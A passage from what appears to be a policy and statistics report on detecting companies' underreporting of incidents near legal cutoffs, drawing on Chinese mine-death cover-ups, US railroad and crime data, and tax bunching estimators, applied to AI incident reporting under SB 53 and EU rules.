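Road deaths that occurred after the seven-day limit counted as natural, which gave officials one way to lower the count. Fisman and Wang cite a 2007 report in the newspaper *Southern Weekly* that said officials had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for at least a week, especially when the province was near its ceiling. This was expensive, but it didn't require a false statement about when or how anyone died.

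Officials could argue about whether a death counted as a workplace death. In October 2007 the regulator explained in a note that accidental deaths at unlicensed firms did count. Presumably some officials had been leaving them out. The note had no legal force, so the practice may have continued.

By June 2015, 20 of the 31 provinces had adopted "No safety, no promotion" rules, which made the promotion of local officials depend on staying within local ceilings. Among provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the chance of exceeding a ceiling fell by about 10 percentage points from 19%, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Below the ceiling, the distribution of ratios was almost the same with and without the rules. These results fit the prediction that bunching grows with the penalty for crossing the cutoff, but they don't show whether local officials prevented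 more deaths or became more willing to help the province hide them.

The density test also misses any undercounting that is the same every year. Each province's ceiling is based on its past reports, so if a province always leaves out a third of its deaths, its ceiling will be a third lower too. The ratio of deaths to ceiling stays the same, and the undercounting causes no bunching. China's official figures give some reason to suspect undercounting. In 2005 the country reported 98,738 road deaths, or 7.6 per 100,000 people, about half the American rate. Its official rate of workplace deaths was almost identical to the American one, which is hard to believe of a much poorer country.

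### More accidents with three deaths than with two

A yearly total can't show what happened to any particular accident. *Where Are the Missing Dead?* (Liu, 2023) uses records of 13,350 accidents from July 2000 to December 2005, collected from a website that carried the same data as the regulator's own site. It compares provinces that built a "death cap" into their workplace safety management system in 2004 with provinces that had no such cap before 2006.

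Liu estimates that the cap reduced reported deaths by 33.8% and reported accidents by 29.4%. The whole decline came from sectors in which officials could not observe one another's accidents. The proposed explanation is that officials competing for the same promotions have a reason to expose a rival's false figures, so they report honestly when their rivals can see the accidents. Road accidents are relatively easy for outsiders to see, since a truck from one province can overturn in another.

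The separate estimates in Liu's appendix make this contrast less certain. Outside road traffic, reported deaths fell by about 42%. The estimate for road deaths is positive but too imprecise to rule out a 42% fall. Even if the difference is real, officials may have found it easier to make mines safer than roads. Liu checked whether chance could explain the main result by randomly picking four provinces without a cap, treating them as if they had one, and repeating this 5,000 times. The estimated effects centered on zero, as expected.

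Liu also estimated the cap's effect on accidents with two deaths and on those with three. Under Chinese rules, an accident with three deaths belongs to a higher class than one with two and goes to higher authorities. If officials had been recording three-death accidents as two-death accidents, the cap should have reduced the number of recorded accidents with three deaths and increased the number with two.

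Three-death and two-death accidents both fell. In the version of the analysis with the most controls, three-death accidents fell by about 44% and two-death accidents by about 35%. The two-death estimate is not statistically significant, but versions with fewer controls gave larger and significant declines. The fall in both groups looks more like non-reporting, or a real fall in accidents, than underclassification.

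The raw counts look even less like bunching below the line at three deaths. More severe accidents are normally rarer, so accidents with two deaths should outnumber those with three, and bunching would widen the gap. Liu's summary statistics instead imply about 970 accidents with two deaths and about 2,500 with three.

The most likely explanation is that the database covers serious accidents better than small ones. Under 2007 regulations, the county government must be told of every workplace accident within an hour, but higher levels of government receive reports only of the more severe ones. A national database built from those reports would contain most three-death accidents and miss many two-death accidents. Liu's data predate the regulations, so this explanation assumes officials already followed a similar practice.

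Ordinary road crashes are evidently missing from the database. It covers about 43,000 deaths over five and a half years, whereas China officially recorded more than twice as many road deaths in 2005 alone. The road accidents in the database killed five people on average, although most fatal crashes kill one.

Accidents with a single death make up about half of the database, which is consistent with small accidents being the ones left out. Single-death accidents are so much more common in reality that even a low recording rate would produce thousands of them, so escalation rules can explain the whole pattern. These rules also make the histogram useless for detecting bunching at three, because the difference in coverage is large enough to hide a few hundred accidents moved from three deaths to two.

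### How mines hid their dead

Cover-ups that failed provide better evidence about individual accidents. In *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, Yang, Krul and Sims (2022) assembled 180 cases from investigation reports, court judgments and news stories. They also describe the four classes China has used to sort accidents since 2007. An accident enters a class if it meets any one of three criteria.

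| Class | Deaths | Injuries | Economic damage in yuan | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million | County government |
| Major | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10–49 million | Prefecture government |
| Serious | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50–99 million | Provincial government |
| Special serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | State Council, the national cabinet |

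These classes are closer to SB 53 than the death ceilings are, because they apply to one accident at a time and count both casualties and financial losses. The mine's managers also make the first report.

In 153 of the 180 cases, the mine tried to hide the accident completely. These accidents killed 4.5 people on average. In the other 27 cases, which killed 13.3 people on average, the mine admitted the accident but understated the number of deaths. Yang and colleagues suggest that managers could conceal a small accident entirely, but a large one was hard to keep from the public, so they reported fewer deaths instead.

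All 27 false tolls put the accident in a lower class, 25 of them by one class and the other two by two classes. At the state-owned Babao mine in Jilin province, an explosion in March 2013 killed 36 people, but the original report gave 29, one short of the 30 that brings in the State Council. An account published by China Labour Bulletin, a labor rights organization, gives the reported toll as 28. In Hunan province in 2017, a mine reported nine deaths from a gas explosion that killed ten.

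These two cases are clear examples of underclassification just below a cutoff. Many of the others may not have been so close to one. The classes are wide, so a mine that reports 12 deaths instead of 35 also drops one class. The study lists three accidents with at least 30 deaths in which the mine gave a false toll, reporting 8, 19 and 29. Only the last would add to a cluster just below 30.

The reported toll of 19 came from the Jiajiabao mine, where an explosion killed 36 miners in July 2005 and the owner had 17 of the bodies taken to neighboring Inner Mongolia and hidden. The head of the local coal bureau, the mine's chief engineer and the deputy head of its rescue team planned this with him. They reported the number of bodies they still had, so the false toll depended on how many they could move. A toll falsified this way will not necessarily fall just under the limit.

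Other mines paid to keep deaths secret. After an accident killed three workers at the Baiyun mine in 2013, the owner offered each family 1.3 million yuan, about $160,000 by the study's conversion. Each family received 1 million at once and would get another 200,000 after one month and the last 100,000 after five if the accident was still secret. The families declared that the men had died of stomach disease. Payments in the cases studied were generally two to three times the national standard for compensation. At the Lijiawa mine, where 35 people died in 2008, officials destroyed evidence and paid journalists 2.6 million yuan, which kept the disaster secret for 85 days.

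Local government officials were clearly involved in about a sixth of the cases, and in four of the five accidents that killed at least 30 people. This matters for detection because the officials who should have checked the mine's report had their own reasons to accept it.

Only 27% of the accidents were discovered within two days. About 5% stayed hidden for more than a year, including one that killed 24 miners and remained secret for over three years. Among 80 cases with official investigation reports, the authorities fined the company in 84% and sent individuals to the courts in 61%, but closed or suspended the mine in only 11%.

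All 180 cover-ups eventually failed, so the study can't show how many others succeeded or what share of those involved a false toll. Investigators and journalists may also take more interest in a false toll when it changed an accident's class, which would help explain why all 27 false tolls did so. The cases show that mines sometimes recorded tolls one death below a legal limit, but not how often.

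### Did the mines get safer anyway?

Manipulation near a cutoff doesn't imply that the long-term trend is false. According to official figures, deaths in Chinese coal mining fell from 3.85 per million tons of coal in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. Yang and colleagues doubt the official story of success, but Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concludes that safety almost certainly improved remarkably. Wright credits economic development, changes in the labor market and in the industry's finances, and a strong push from the state.

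Wright's argument is stronger. If the true death rate had stayed at 3.85, mines in 2019 would have had to hide 98% of their deaths. Even if they hid half, the true rate would have been 0.16, still a fall of 96%. China Labour Bulletin's *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020* (2021) offers some outside confirmation, reporting that the official count of 225 coal mining deaths in 2020 was roughly in line with the organization's own data. Outsiders will also miss a well-hidden accident, but probably not thousands of deaths a year.

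Chan and Gao (2012), in *Death versus GDP!*, treat the fall in workplace deaths as evidence that the targets worked, but also associate the targets with more dishonest reporting of death tolls. A cutoff can therefore reduce harm while making the statistics less accurate. Bunching in AI incident records would give an auditor reason to distrust the figures near the cutoff, but not to conclude that reporting laws had failed to reduce harm.

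The moving ceilings may have made underreporting grow from year to year. A province's reported deaths strongly predicted its next ceiling, so a province that hid 50 deaths one year would probably face a lower limit the next and might have to hide more to stay under it. This link also gave officials a reason not to report too few deaths. Fisman and Wang checked whether provinces inflated their counts to get a higher ceiling later and found no sign of it. The cutoffs in SB 53 are fixed, so understating one incident doesn't make it harder for a company to keep the next one below the cutoff.

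### Damage estimates on American railroads

American railroads have long had to report every equipment accident that causes more than a set dollar amount of damage (Federal Railroad Administration, 2019). The railroads estimate the damage themselves.

GAO, Congress's audit agency, checked how well this worked in *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989). The auditors visited five railroads and compared their reports with the companies' own records. Of 532 unreported accidents, the railroads should have reported 52. In 171 accident cases, the railroads had understated the damage by $3.5 million, or 52% by GAO's calculation. GAO apparently calculated that percentage from the reported figure, which would make the true damage about one and a half times what the railroads reported. It clearly used this method for working days lost to injuries, where the railroads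 reported 2,176 and the records showed 8,023.

The railroads generally relied on the first estimates made at the scene of an accident, which often proved wrong, and their safety offices didn't collect better figures before filing. One railroad used estimates from its repair shops instead, and its reports were accurate. The other companies had this information too, but no one was required to collect it. GAO did not accuse the railroads of deliberate misreporting.

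An auditor of AI incidents could easily mistake this kind of error for strategic underclassification, because both leave reportable accidents below the cutoff and a higher figure in the company's files than in its report. A histogram may help distinguish them. Understating every accident by about a third would shift the whole distribution, as a general improvement in safety would, without bunching accidents just below the cutoff. GAO didn't test for bunching, so its audit doesn't show whether some railroads also underclassified accidents deliberately.

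Police faced a similar cutoff in the early 1970s, when the FBI's main crime index counted a theft only if the stolen property was worth at least $50. Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, point out that a police department could lower its crime rate by valuing goods at $49. The police were appraising property they couldn't see, so errors in either direction were easy to excuse. Robbery was harder to downgrade because the victim was there and might object. Fisman and Wang's smaller drops for fires and multiple-death accidents fit the same pattern, with less room for adjustment when there are more witnesses.

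### From provinces and mines to AI companies

The Chinese death ceilings applied to a year's total, while SB 53 applies to a single incident, so a casualty count is harder to understate under SB 53. An average province that was 1% over its ceiling had to remove about 30 deaths from a list of nearly 3,000, and a list that long is bound to contain some doubtful cases. An AI company with 60 casualties from one cyberattack would have to remove ten, a sixth of the total, to get down to 50. Damage estimates are more like the Chinese totals, because a billion-dollar loss might consist of thousands of separate claims.

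Because the totals were annual, Fisman and Wang could also compare the third quarter with the end of the year. That comparison isn't possible for a single incident, but companies revise their damage estimates as an investigation goes on, and an auditor with the dated drafts could compare the first estimates with the final ones. If the first estimates were spread smoothly around $1 billion and the final ones had a gap just above it, that would be much stronger evidence of strategic underclassification than the final figures alone.

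The people who count the deaths also differ. Chinese officials ran the governments that collected the death counts, and some helped mines hide accidents, whereas an AI company has no such power over the hospitals and coroners who count the dead. But mining companies controlled the accident site and much of the evidence, as an AI company controls its logs. The Chinese cases are therefore a better guide to disputes over whether a model caused the harm, or how much data it destroyed, than to disputes over how many people died.

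The biggest difference between these death counts and AI incidents is the number of cases. Fisman and Wang had 248 observations of overall deaths, most of them close to the cutoff because the regulator had set the ceilings close to past counts. Nothing similar concentrates AI incidents around SB 53's cutoffs of 50 casualties or $1 billion. With a tenth as many observations and an equally large drop at the cutoff, the z-statistic would shrink from −4.23 to about −1.3, which is not statistically significant. Even 25 incidents near SB 53's cutoffs would require a long series of disasters. Self-driving car crashes should provide enough cases near the $1,000 damage cutoff much sooner, although companies may not have to report crashes below it.

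## Collecting records from both sides of the cutoff

If companies filed crash reports only for damage above $1,000, even thousands of reports would leave out the range below $1,000 where bunching appears. Statisticians call a list with cases on only one side of a cutoff *truncated data*. SB 53 creates the same problem because companies don't have to report incidents below its cutoffs.

In the imaginary register of damage figures, companies moved 12 incidents from just above $1 billion to just below it. The state would see only the lower part of this table:

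| Damage | Incidents in company logs | Reports to the state |
|---|---|---|
| $800–900 million | 12 | None required |
| $900 million–$1 billion | 22 | None required |
| $1.0–1.1 billion | 2 | 2 |
| $1.1–1.2 billion | 3 | 3 |
| $1.2–1.3 billion | 7 | 7 |

The pile of 22 incidents no longer appears. The remaining clue is that incidents become more common as damage rises from $1 billion to $1.3 billion, when they usually become less common. To estimate how many are missing, the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution and extend it downward from the bar of seven incidents.

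The estimated number of missing incidents depends heavily on how the analyst assumes frequency changes with damage. If incidents of every size were equally common, the two bars above the cutoff should hold 14 incidents instead of five, so nine are missing. If frequency falls with the square of the damage, they should hold about 18, so 13 are missing. If it falls with the cube, about 16 are missing. Incidents far above $1.3 billion could help the analyst choose between these assumptions, but there will be very few of them.

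Even a correct count of the incidents missing from above the cutoff would not show whether companies had understated their severity, left them out of their logs or reduced the harm. Records from below the cutoff would at least let investigators distinguish the unrecorded incidents from the others.

Voluntary disclosures like OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in don't supply the missing records from below the cutoff, because a company that had just lowered an estimate from $1.05 billion to $990 million would be unlikely to want to publicize the change. The US health department, by contrast, has records of data breaches on both sides of its 500-person cutoff, because it also receives yearly reports of the smaller ones.

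### What the record should contain

An auditor needs a record of every incident above a floor set far below the cutoff. For SB 53, $100 million or one casualty would be a reasonable floor. A floor of $900 million would be too high because it would leave out the undisturbed incidents needed to estimate the counterfactual distribution.

The $100 million floor is also a cutoff, so companies might understate incidents to keep them out of the log. The incentive should be weak, because logging an incident internally is much less of a burden than reporting it to the state. Any bunching below $100 million would also be too far from $1 billion to affect the estimate there. The floor should apply to the top of the company's range of estimates. Otherwise, a company could leave out an incident because its best guess was $95 million, even if its range ran from $60 million to $1.1 billion.

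*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) offers a reporting template that covers part of what an auditor needs. The initial, follow-up and final reports on an incident share an ID, and each gets an automatic timestamp. The reporter marks the number of people affected and the economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. But the template has only one entry for economic damage, so it doesn't show what the company left out of the total, which an auditor looking for underclassification also needs to see.

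| Field | What the company records | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Severity figure | Low, central and high estimates, unrounded, with the method behind each | Picking the lowest of several defensible figures |
| Damage components | An amount for every category of loss, including those left out of the total | Dropping ransom, overtime or recovery costs |
| Casualty list | One line per person, with dates, medical outcome, cause and whether the person counts | Downgrading serious injuries, ending the count early, disputing causes one patient at a time |
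| Revisions | Every earlier figure, with its time, author and reason | Lowering an estimate once it appears to cross the cutoff |
| Knowledge | When each alert, complaint or outside warning arrived, and who read it | Delaying "discovery," or ceasing to estimate while losses are still growing |
| Classification | The legal clause considered, the decision, the reasons and who decided | Describing a loss of control as ordinary misuse |
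| Links | Other events with the same flaw, model, customer or attacker | Splitting one incident into several |

The entries that the company excluded are often the most informative. In the earlier hospital example, an auditor can't check the total of exactly 50 casualties from the number alone. If the company provides a list that also includes the stroke patient, marked "recovered, not serious," a doctor can dispute that classification.

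Revisions to damage estimates matter for a similar reason. Suppose the engineers estimate the damage at $1.12 billion on day 6, the finance department lowers it to $1.07 billion on day 9, and on day 13 a lawyer removes $85 million of staff overtime, leaving a final figure of $985 million. Every step could be correct, but an auditor who saw only the final figure would have no reason to ask about the overtime. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing monitoring records so that unauthorized changes are detectable. Damage estimates should be stored the same way, or a company could overwrite the first two unnoticed.

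The company's automatic alerts alone won't establish when it knew about an incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The record therefore also has to include customer complaints and messages from other companies.

An AI company can record that events are linked without deciding whether they were one incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 has no provision for adding up related incidents, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, requires firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. An AI company could note that three hospital attacks exploited the same flaw and let the auditor decide whether to combine them.

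An auditor cannot use these fields to find incidents that were never logged. To find those, the auditor has to compare the log with a list kept by someone else, which is part of the audit of individual files.

### The records that exist in 2026

Companies supply both the reports that California and Europe require and the data on US vehicle crashes. Three public databases draw on the news instead. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the same incidents, which number 1,600 according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically collects events from news articles.

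| Records | Size in late 2026 | Severity | Supplier | Cases below a legal cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 reports | No public count | No figure required | Developers; the public may also report | Not required |
| EU reports on general-purpose AI | No public count | Description of the harm, with updates | Providers | None below "serious," but possibly both sides of California's cutoffs |
| US vehicle crash files | Several thousand crashes | Injury classes; damage as yes or no | Manufacturers and operators | Some minor crashes from before June 2025 |
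| AI Incident Database | IDs up to 1618 by the end of July | Verbal labels on some incidents | Public submissions and editors | Yes, most of the database |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 incidents | Five levels for each type of harm | Language model reading the AI Incident Database | Yes, from the same incidents |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 incidents and hazards | Types of harm; no casualty or damage field in the listings | Automated processing of news | Yes, including events with no harm |

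None of them could support a test for bunching at 50 casualties or $1 billion today.

California will provide little data to test even after companies start filing reports. The law, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires companies to give the reasons an incident qualifies, but not a damage figure or a casualty count. A company could apparently comply by writing that the damage exceeded $1 billion. Cal OES must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, and the annual summary will cover the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Ziosi and colleagues include getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

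Companies' own records may not be much better. CalMatters, a California news outlet, reported that only three of the 13 companies in a Stanford group's study regularly produced incident reports. The study was about transparency, so some of the other ten may keep good logs that outsiders never see.

European reports should contain more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that the code of practice requires companies to describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected and the chain of events. They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident that took six months to resolve would produce about six dated updates, which could preserve the early estimates that an auditor wants. According to act legal, companies must also record which information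 was missing from the first report.

The European files could also help detect underclassification near California's cutoffs. The European reporting duty starts at one death, so incidents with 30, 49 and 55 deaths would all be in the same file if they fell within its scope. European officials would then have cases from both sides of the California cutoff. A company that had recorded 49 casualties for California would probably give Europe the same number, so the understatement would remain, but officials could see the cluster of cases at 49.

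This would work better for deaths than for damage, which has no numerical threshold in Europe. Sidhu and colleagues also find that the Commission's questions about who was affected focus narrowly on users. A patient in a hospital attacked by an AI agent is not a user of the model, so a file could describe the attack at length and still lack the number an analyst would plot.

The US crash files are larger, and anyone can download them. They record property damage only as yes or no, so we can't use them to make a histogram of repair bills around $1,000. The rule change allows another approach, because the monthly reports from before June 2025 include crashes on both sides of what later became the cutoff.

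An analyst could compare the number of minor crashes reported per million miles before and after the change. If repair invoices show that 20% of the earlier crashes cost less than $1,000, but the reported rate falls by 45%, some companies might be pricing $1,200 repairs at $900. Better cars or the other changes to the order might also explain the drop, so the comparison would only identify companies whose invoices deserve a closer look.

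### Why news reports can't replace company records

The AI Incident Database is useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but its editors don't collect a random sample. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that accounts of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led to a deliberate search for earlier cases there. The search contributed to a cluster of Kosovo incidents among the 148 the database added from May to July. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

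Most of those 148 incidents are also far below SB 53's cutoffs. The largest group is 27 entries on scams, impersonation and fraud. One victim lost $13,000 to a voice-cloning scam, and another lost nearly $1 million in a cryptocurrency scheme that used a fake video of Canada's prime minister. Even thousands of cases like these would provide very little evidence of how companies count damage near $1 billion.

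These databases rarely record severity as a number. One of the older scales in the AI Incident Database labels an incident "severe" when a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed," so a death and a near miss can get the same label. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database hosts several classification schemes, none of which covers all its incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a more systematic scale, which describes five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzed a June 2026 export containing 44,940 severity ratings for 1,498 incidents. A rating on a five-level scale can't show whether an incident fell just below a cutoff or far below it. The export also has fields for the number of people, which are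 closer to what an analyst needs, though they depend on what the original reports mentioned.

Careful readers of the same news reports often disagree about severity. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed at least that well with the ratings the reviewers settled on after discussion. The pilot was small, and the reviewers' differing experience may explain some of the disagreement, but incomplete reports probably contributed too. Experts who often disagree about which of five severity levels applies are unlikely to reliably distinguish 49 casualties from 51.

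In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) had estimated from spot checks that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. Errors were less common for harms that can be counted. This is mildly encouraging for rating deaths and financial losses, but an error of even one level could place an incident far from its true position.

The OECD monitor has more than ten times as many entries, but many describe events that haven't happened. One entry from December 2, 2026 covers Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction and lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)". Another reports a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset values could fall by $500 trillion. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists severity among the details that the monitor generates, but an analyst who extracted dollar figures from the entries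 would mix predicted losses with actual ones.

A more careful database of news reports would still have two problems. Journalists often rely on the company for the number of casualties or the size of the loss, so a figure understated in the company's log would be understated in the press as well. Crossing the cutoff may also attract coverage. If it leads to an official investigation, reporters might learn of every incident above $1 billion but only 40% of those below it. An honest register of 12, 10, 9, 8 and 7 incidents would then appear in the news as about 5, 4, 9, 8 and 7. In the register with bunching, the 22 incidents just below the cutoff would appear as about nine.

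Incidents inside a developer's systems may never reach the news. Gomez and colleagues observe that AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a dangerous event early, and that they have the least incentive to report it. But developers often can't see the harm that follows elsewhere. An auditor therefore needs the developer's logs to learn what the model did, and outside records to learn how much damage it caused.

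### Severity figures from outside the company

Insurers are the most promising source of records on damage. A business that loses money in an AI incident has a strong incentive to claim the full loss, and its insurer has an incentive to challenge inflated claims, so the final payment reflects some scrutiny from both sides.

Suppose a developer records damage of $960 million. Insurers have paid the victims $620 million, the victims have paid $130 million in deductibles, and invoices from uninsured victims come to $330 million. These add up to $1.08 billion. An auditor would need to check whether the extra $120 million is property damage under SB 53 or another kind of loss, such as missed sales. Policy limits can also make a payment much smaller than the loss, so the auditor needs the adjuster's full estimate as well as the amount paid.

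Public accounts of an incident rarely contain enough detail for this work. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes a format for recording AI losses that separates publicly available evidence from the evidence an insurance claim would need. An auditor could use the same distinction to decide which invoices, system logs and contracts to request.

Hospitals can provide admission dates, diagnoses and outcomes, and coroners can provide causes of death. Their staff usually have no stake in whether an AI company reports an incident, but they may not know that AI was involved, so the auditor has to start with a list of affected hospitals and dates. Medical privacy rules would probably require the hospital, or an official with legal access, to match the names and return only a count. Hospital records would help most with serious injuries, where companies have the most room for judgment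 in counting casualties.

Court records come later and need more caution. A plaintiff may exaggerate the loss in a complaint, and a settlement reflects the risk of losing at trial as well as the damage. Trial findings are more reliable, but they may arrive years after the incident, and most lawsuits settle first. Documents the parties exchange before trial can be more useful than the outcome, since they may include the company's early estimates.

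Affected businesses know their own losses before anyone else does. A cloud provider can count the servers it replaced, and a hospital group can count the operations it canceled. But no single victim sees the whole incident, so the auditor has to combine their records. The same loss can appear in a victim's accounts, an insurance claim and a lawsuit, and the auditor has to match these entries before adding them up. If each loss were counted twice, an honest estimate of $700 million might look like an understatement of a $1.4 billion incident.

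### Publishing counts without hiding the cutoff

Companies have fair reasons to keep incident files private. A detailed account of a cyberattack could help other attackers, and casualty lists contain medical information. But a test for bunching requires only the number of incidents in each range of severity, which an authority could publish without names, dates or technical details.

One boundary between the table's rows must fall exactly at the cutoff, with rows of equal width on each side. A single row for $500 million to $1.5 billion would combine the excess of incidents below the cutoff with the shortage above it, hiding both. An incident with exactly 50 casualties belongs in the lower row, because a row for "50–59" would mix incidents that companies don't have to report with incidents that they do.

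Agencies often withhold counts below five or ten so that nobody can identify the people or companies behind them. In the imaginary register, a minimum of five would remove the 2 and the 3 just above the cutoff, which are the evidence that incidents are missing. An agency could avoid this by combining several years, pooling records with other states that use the same cutoffs, or using wider rows that don't cross the cutoff.

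The agency could also add a small random number to every count before publishing it. This technique comes from *differential privacy*, which limits what readers can learn about any one case. With a common setting, the random number is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. That would make it hard to tell whether a particular incident was in the data, but counts of 22 and 2 would still look very different. If there are only three or four incidents, the noise would obscure the counts, and the agency would do better to let an auditor see the originals under a confidentiality agreement.

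Authorities could also publish how estimates moved. For all incidents whose damage estimate was ever between $800 million and $1.2 billion, four numbers would be enough:

| | Final estimate at or below $1 billion | Final estimate above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate at or below $1 billion | 20 | 2 |
| First estimate above $1 billion | 11 | 6 |

In this invented example, 11 estimates fell below the cutoff after revision and only two rose above it. Honest revisions should go in both directions, and GAO's audit of the railroads suggests that early damage estimates tend to be too low. This imbalance would give an auditor good reason to open the 11 files, and publishing the two counts would reveal nothing about any particular company.

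## Estimating the excess below a damage cutoff

An analyst with records from both sides of a cutoff can count the incidents just below it. To estimate how many of them are excess, the analyst also needs the counterfactual distribution, which was given in the example of the imaginary register of billion-dollar incidents.

Economists worked out how to estimate that distribution from millions of tax returns. Billion-dollar AI incidents will never be that common, so this example uses a lower cutoff. Suppose a state requires a report on every AI incident that causes more than $1 million in damage, and an auditor has obtained logs of a few hundred incidents around that size.

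### The estimator step by step

The analyst first sorts the incidents into bins of equal width, with one boundary exactly at the cutoff. Near $1 million, bins of $10,000 would hold about two incidents each, and the histogram would be mostly noise. A single bin from $500,000 to $1 million would normally hold about 200 incidents. Chance typically moves a count of that size by 14, so 19 extra incidents could easily go unnoticed. Bins of $100,000 are a reasonable compromise.

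The analyst then marks the affected window, the range in which the cutoff may have changed the counts. Here it runs from $0.9 million to $1.3 million. It extends further above the cutoff than below because the true damages of understated incidents are spread widely above the cutoff, while their reported damages cluster just below it.

The next step is to fit a smooth curve to the bars outside the window. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used a polynomial for tax returns from Pakistan. In their regression, the number of cases in a bar at position *x* is

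count = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*x*² + … + β₉*x*⁹ + γ + error.

γ is a separate adjustment for each bar inside the window and is zero elsewhere. It lets the regression match those bars exactly, whatever their height, so they don't influence the βs. To get the counterfactual distribution, the analyst drops γ and calculates the rest of the formula for every bar, which extends the curve across the window.

A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, which is too many for a few dozen short bars. The example uses a *power law* instead, a curve that often describes quantities with many small cases and a few enormous ones. The number of incidents with damage above *x* is proportional to 1/*x*. If *x* is in millions of dollars and the number is 200/*x*, then 200 incidents exceed $1 million, 100 exceed $2 million and 20 exceed $10 million. The expected count in a bar is the difference between two such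 numbers. For the bar just below the cutoff it is

200/0.9 − 200/1.0 = 222.2 − 200 = 22.2.

| Damage | Expected without a cutoff | Recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7–0.8 million | 35.7 | 36 | +0.3 |
| $0.8–0.9 million | 27.8 | 28 | +0.2 |
| $0.9–1.0 million | 22.2 | 41 | +18.8 |
| $1.0–1.1 million | 18.2 | 7 | −11.2 |
| $1.1–1.2 million | 15.2 | 9 | −6.2 |
| $1.2–1.3 million | 12.8 | 12 | −0.8 |
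| $1.3–1.4 million | 11.0 | 11 | 0.0 |

The excess mass *B* and the missing mass *M* are sums over the bars in the window:

*B* = sum of (recorded − expected) below the cutoff = 18.8

*M* = sum of (expected − recorded) above the cutoff = 11.2 + 6.2 + 0.8 = 18.2

Researchers usually divide *B* by the expected count per bar, which gives 18.8/22.2, or 0.85. The bar just below the cutoff therefore holds 85% more incidents than expected. The missing mass is easier to interpret as a share of all incidents expected above the cutoff. It is 18.2 out of 200, so about 9% of the incidents expected in the reportable range are missing from it.

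If companies moved incidents below the cutoff and did nothing else, *B* and *M* should be equal. An analyst can use this to choose the window's upper edge. As the edge moves up from the cutoff, the running total of missing incidents is 11.2 at $1.1 million, 17.3 at $1.2 million and 18.2 at $1.3 million, after which it stops growing. The total at $1.3 million is within one incident of the excess, so that is a sensible place to stop.

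The number of missing incidents also falls with distance from the cutoff, as expected. Waseem explains in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* that the gap above a notch is normally triangular rather than rectangular, because the gain from moving below the notch shrinks to zero as the starting point gets farther away.

Requiring *B* and *M* to balance is a check, but it also assumes that no incidents go unreported. An auditor who suspects non-reporting should estimate the two numbers separately and look at the difference.

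### How large is the margin of error?

Tax researchers usually calculate the margin of error with a *bootstrap*, creating many artificial datasets from the real one and repeating the estimate on each. Kleven and Waseem made new sets of counts by drawing at random from the errors left over from their regression, then refitted the curve to each set. The standard deviation of the resulting estimates is the standard error.

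This bootstrap works badly for a small incident log. In the example, the bars outside the window lie almost exactly on the curve, so the leftover errors are tiny, and reshuffling them would give a standard error close to zero. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) used the same bootstrap on Danish tax data in *Adjustment Costs and Labor Supply Elasticities*, and they explain that their standard error measures how well the polynomial fits rather than sampling error. They could ignore sampling error because they had the whole population of taxpayers. Whether an accident does $980,000 or $1.02 million of damage is partly luck, and with only a few hundred incidents, an auditor wants to know whether luck could have produced the excess below the cutoff.

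A better bootstrap for incidents would redraw each bar's count from a Poisson distribution centered on the recorded count, because counts of independent accidents vary that way. If the analyst refits the 1/*x* curve to the three outside bars each time, the standard error of the excess is about 7, and the 95% range runs from roughly 5 to 32 incidents. The range is wide but excludes zero. If the curve is right, a bar that should hold 22.2 incidents would hold 41 or more by chance less than once in 4,000 tries.

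### From American tax credits to Pakistan's notches

The method was first used to study kinks, the incomes at which the tax rate changes. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points*, Saez (2010) searched US tax returns for bunching at these incomes. He found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found bunching where income tax liability begins, but none at any other kink. Self-employed people report their own incomes, and Saez notes that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the pattern at the credit's first kink. AI companies also estimate their own damage figures, so they are more like the self-employed than like employees.

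Saez's main idea was to work backward from the size of the pile to the strength of the response. If taxpayers within some distance of the kink all move to it, then

excess mass ≈ height of the counterfactual distribution × width of the range they came from.

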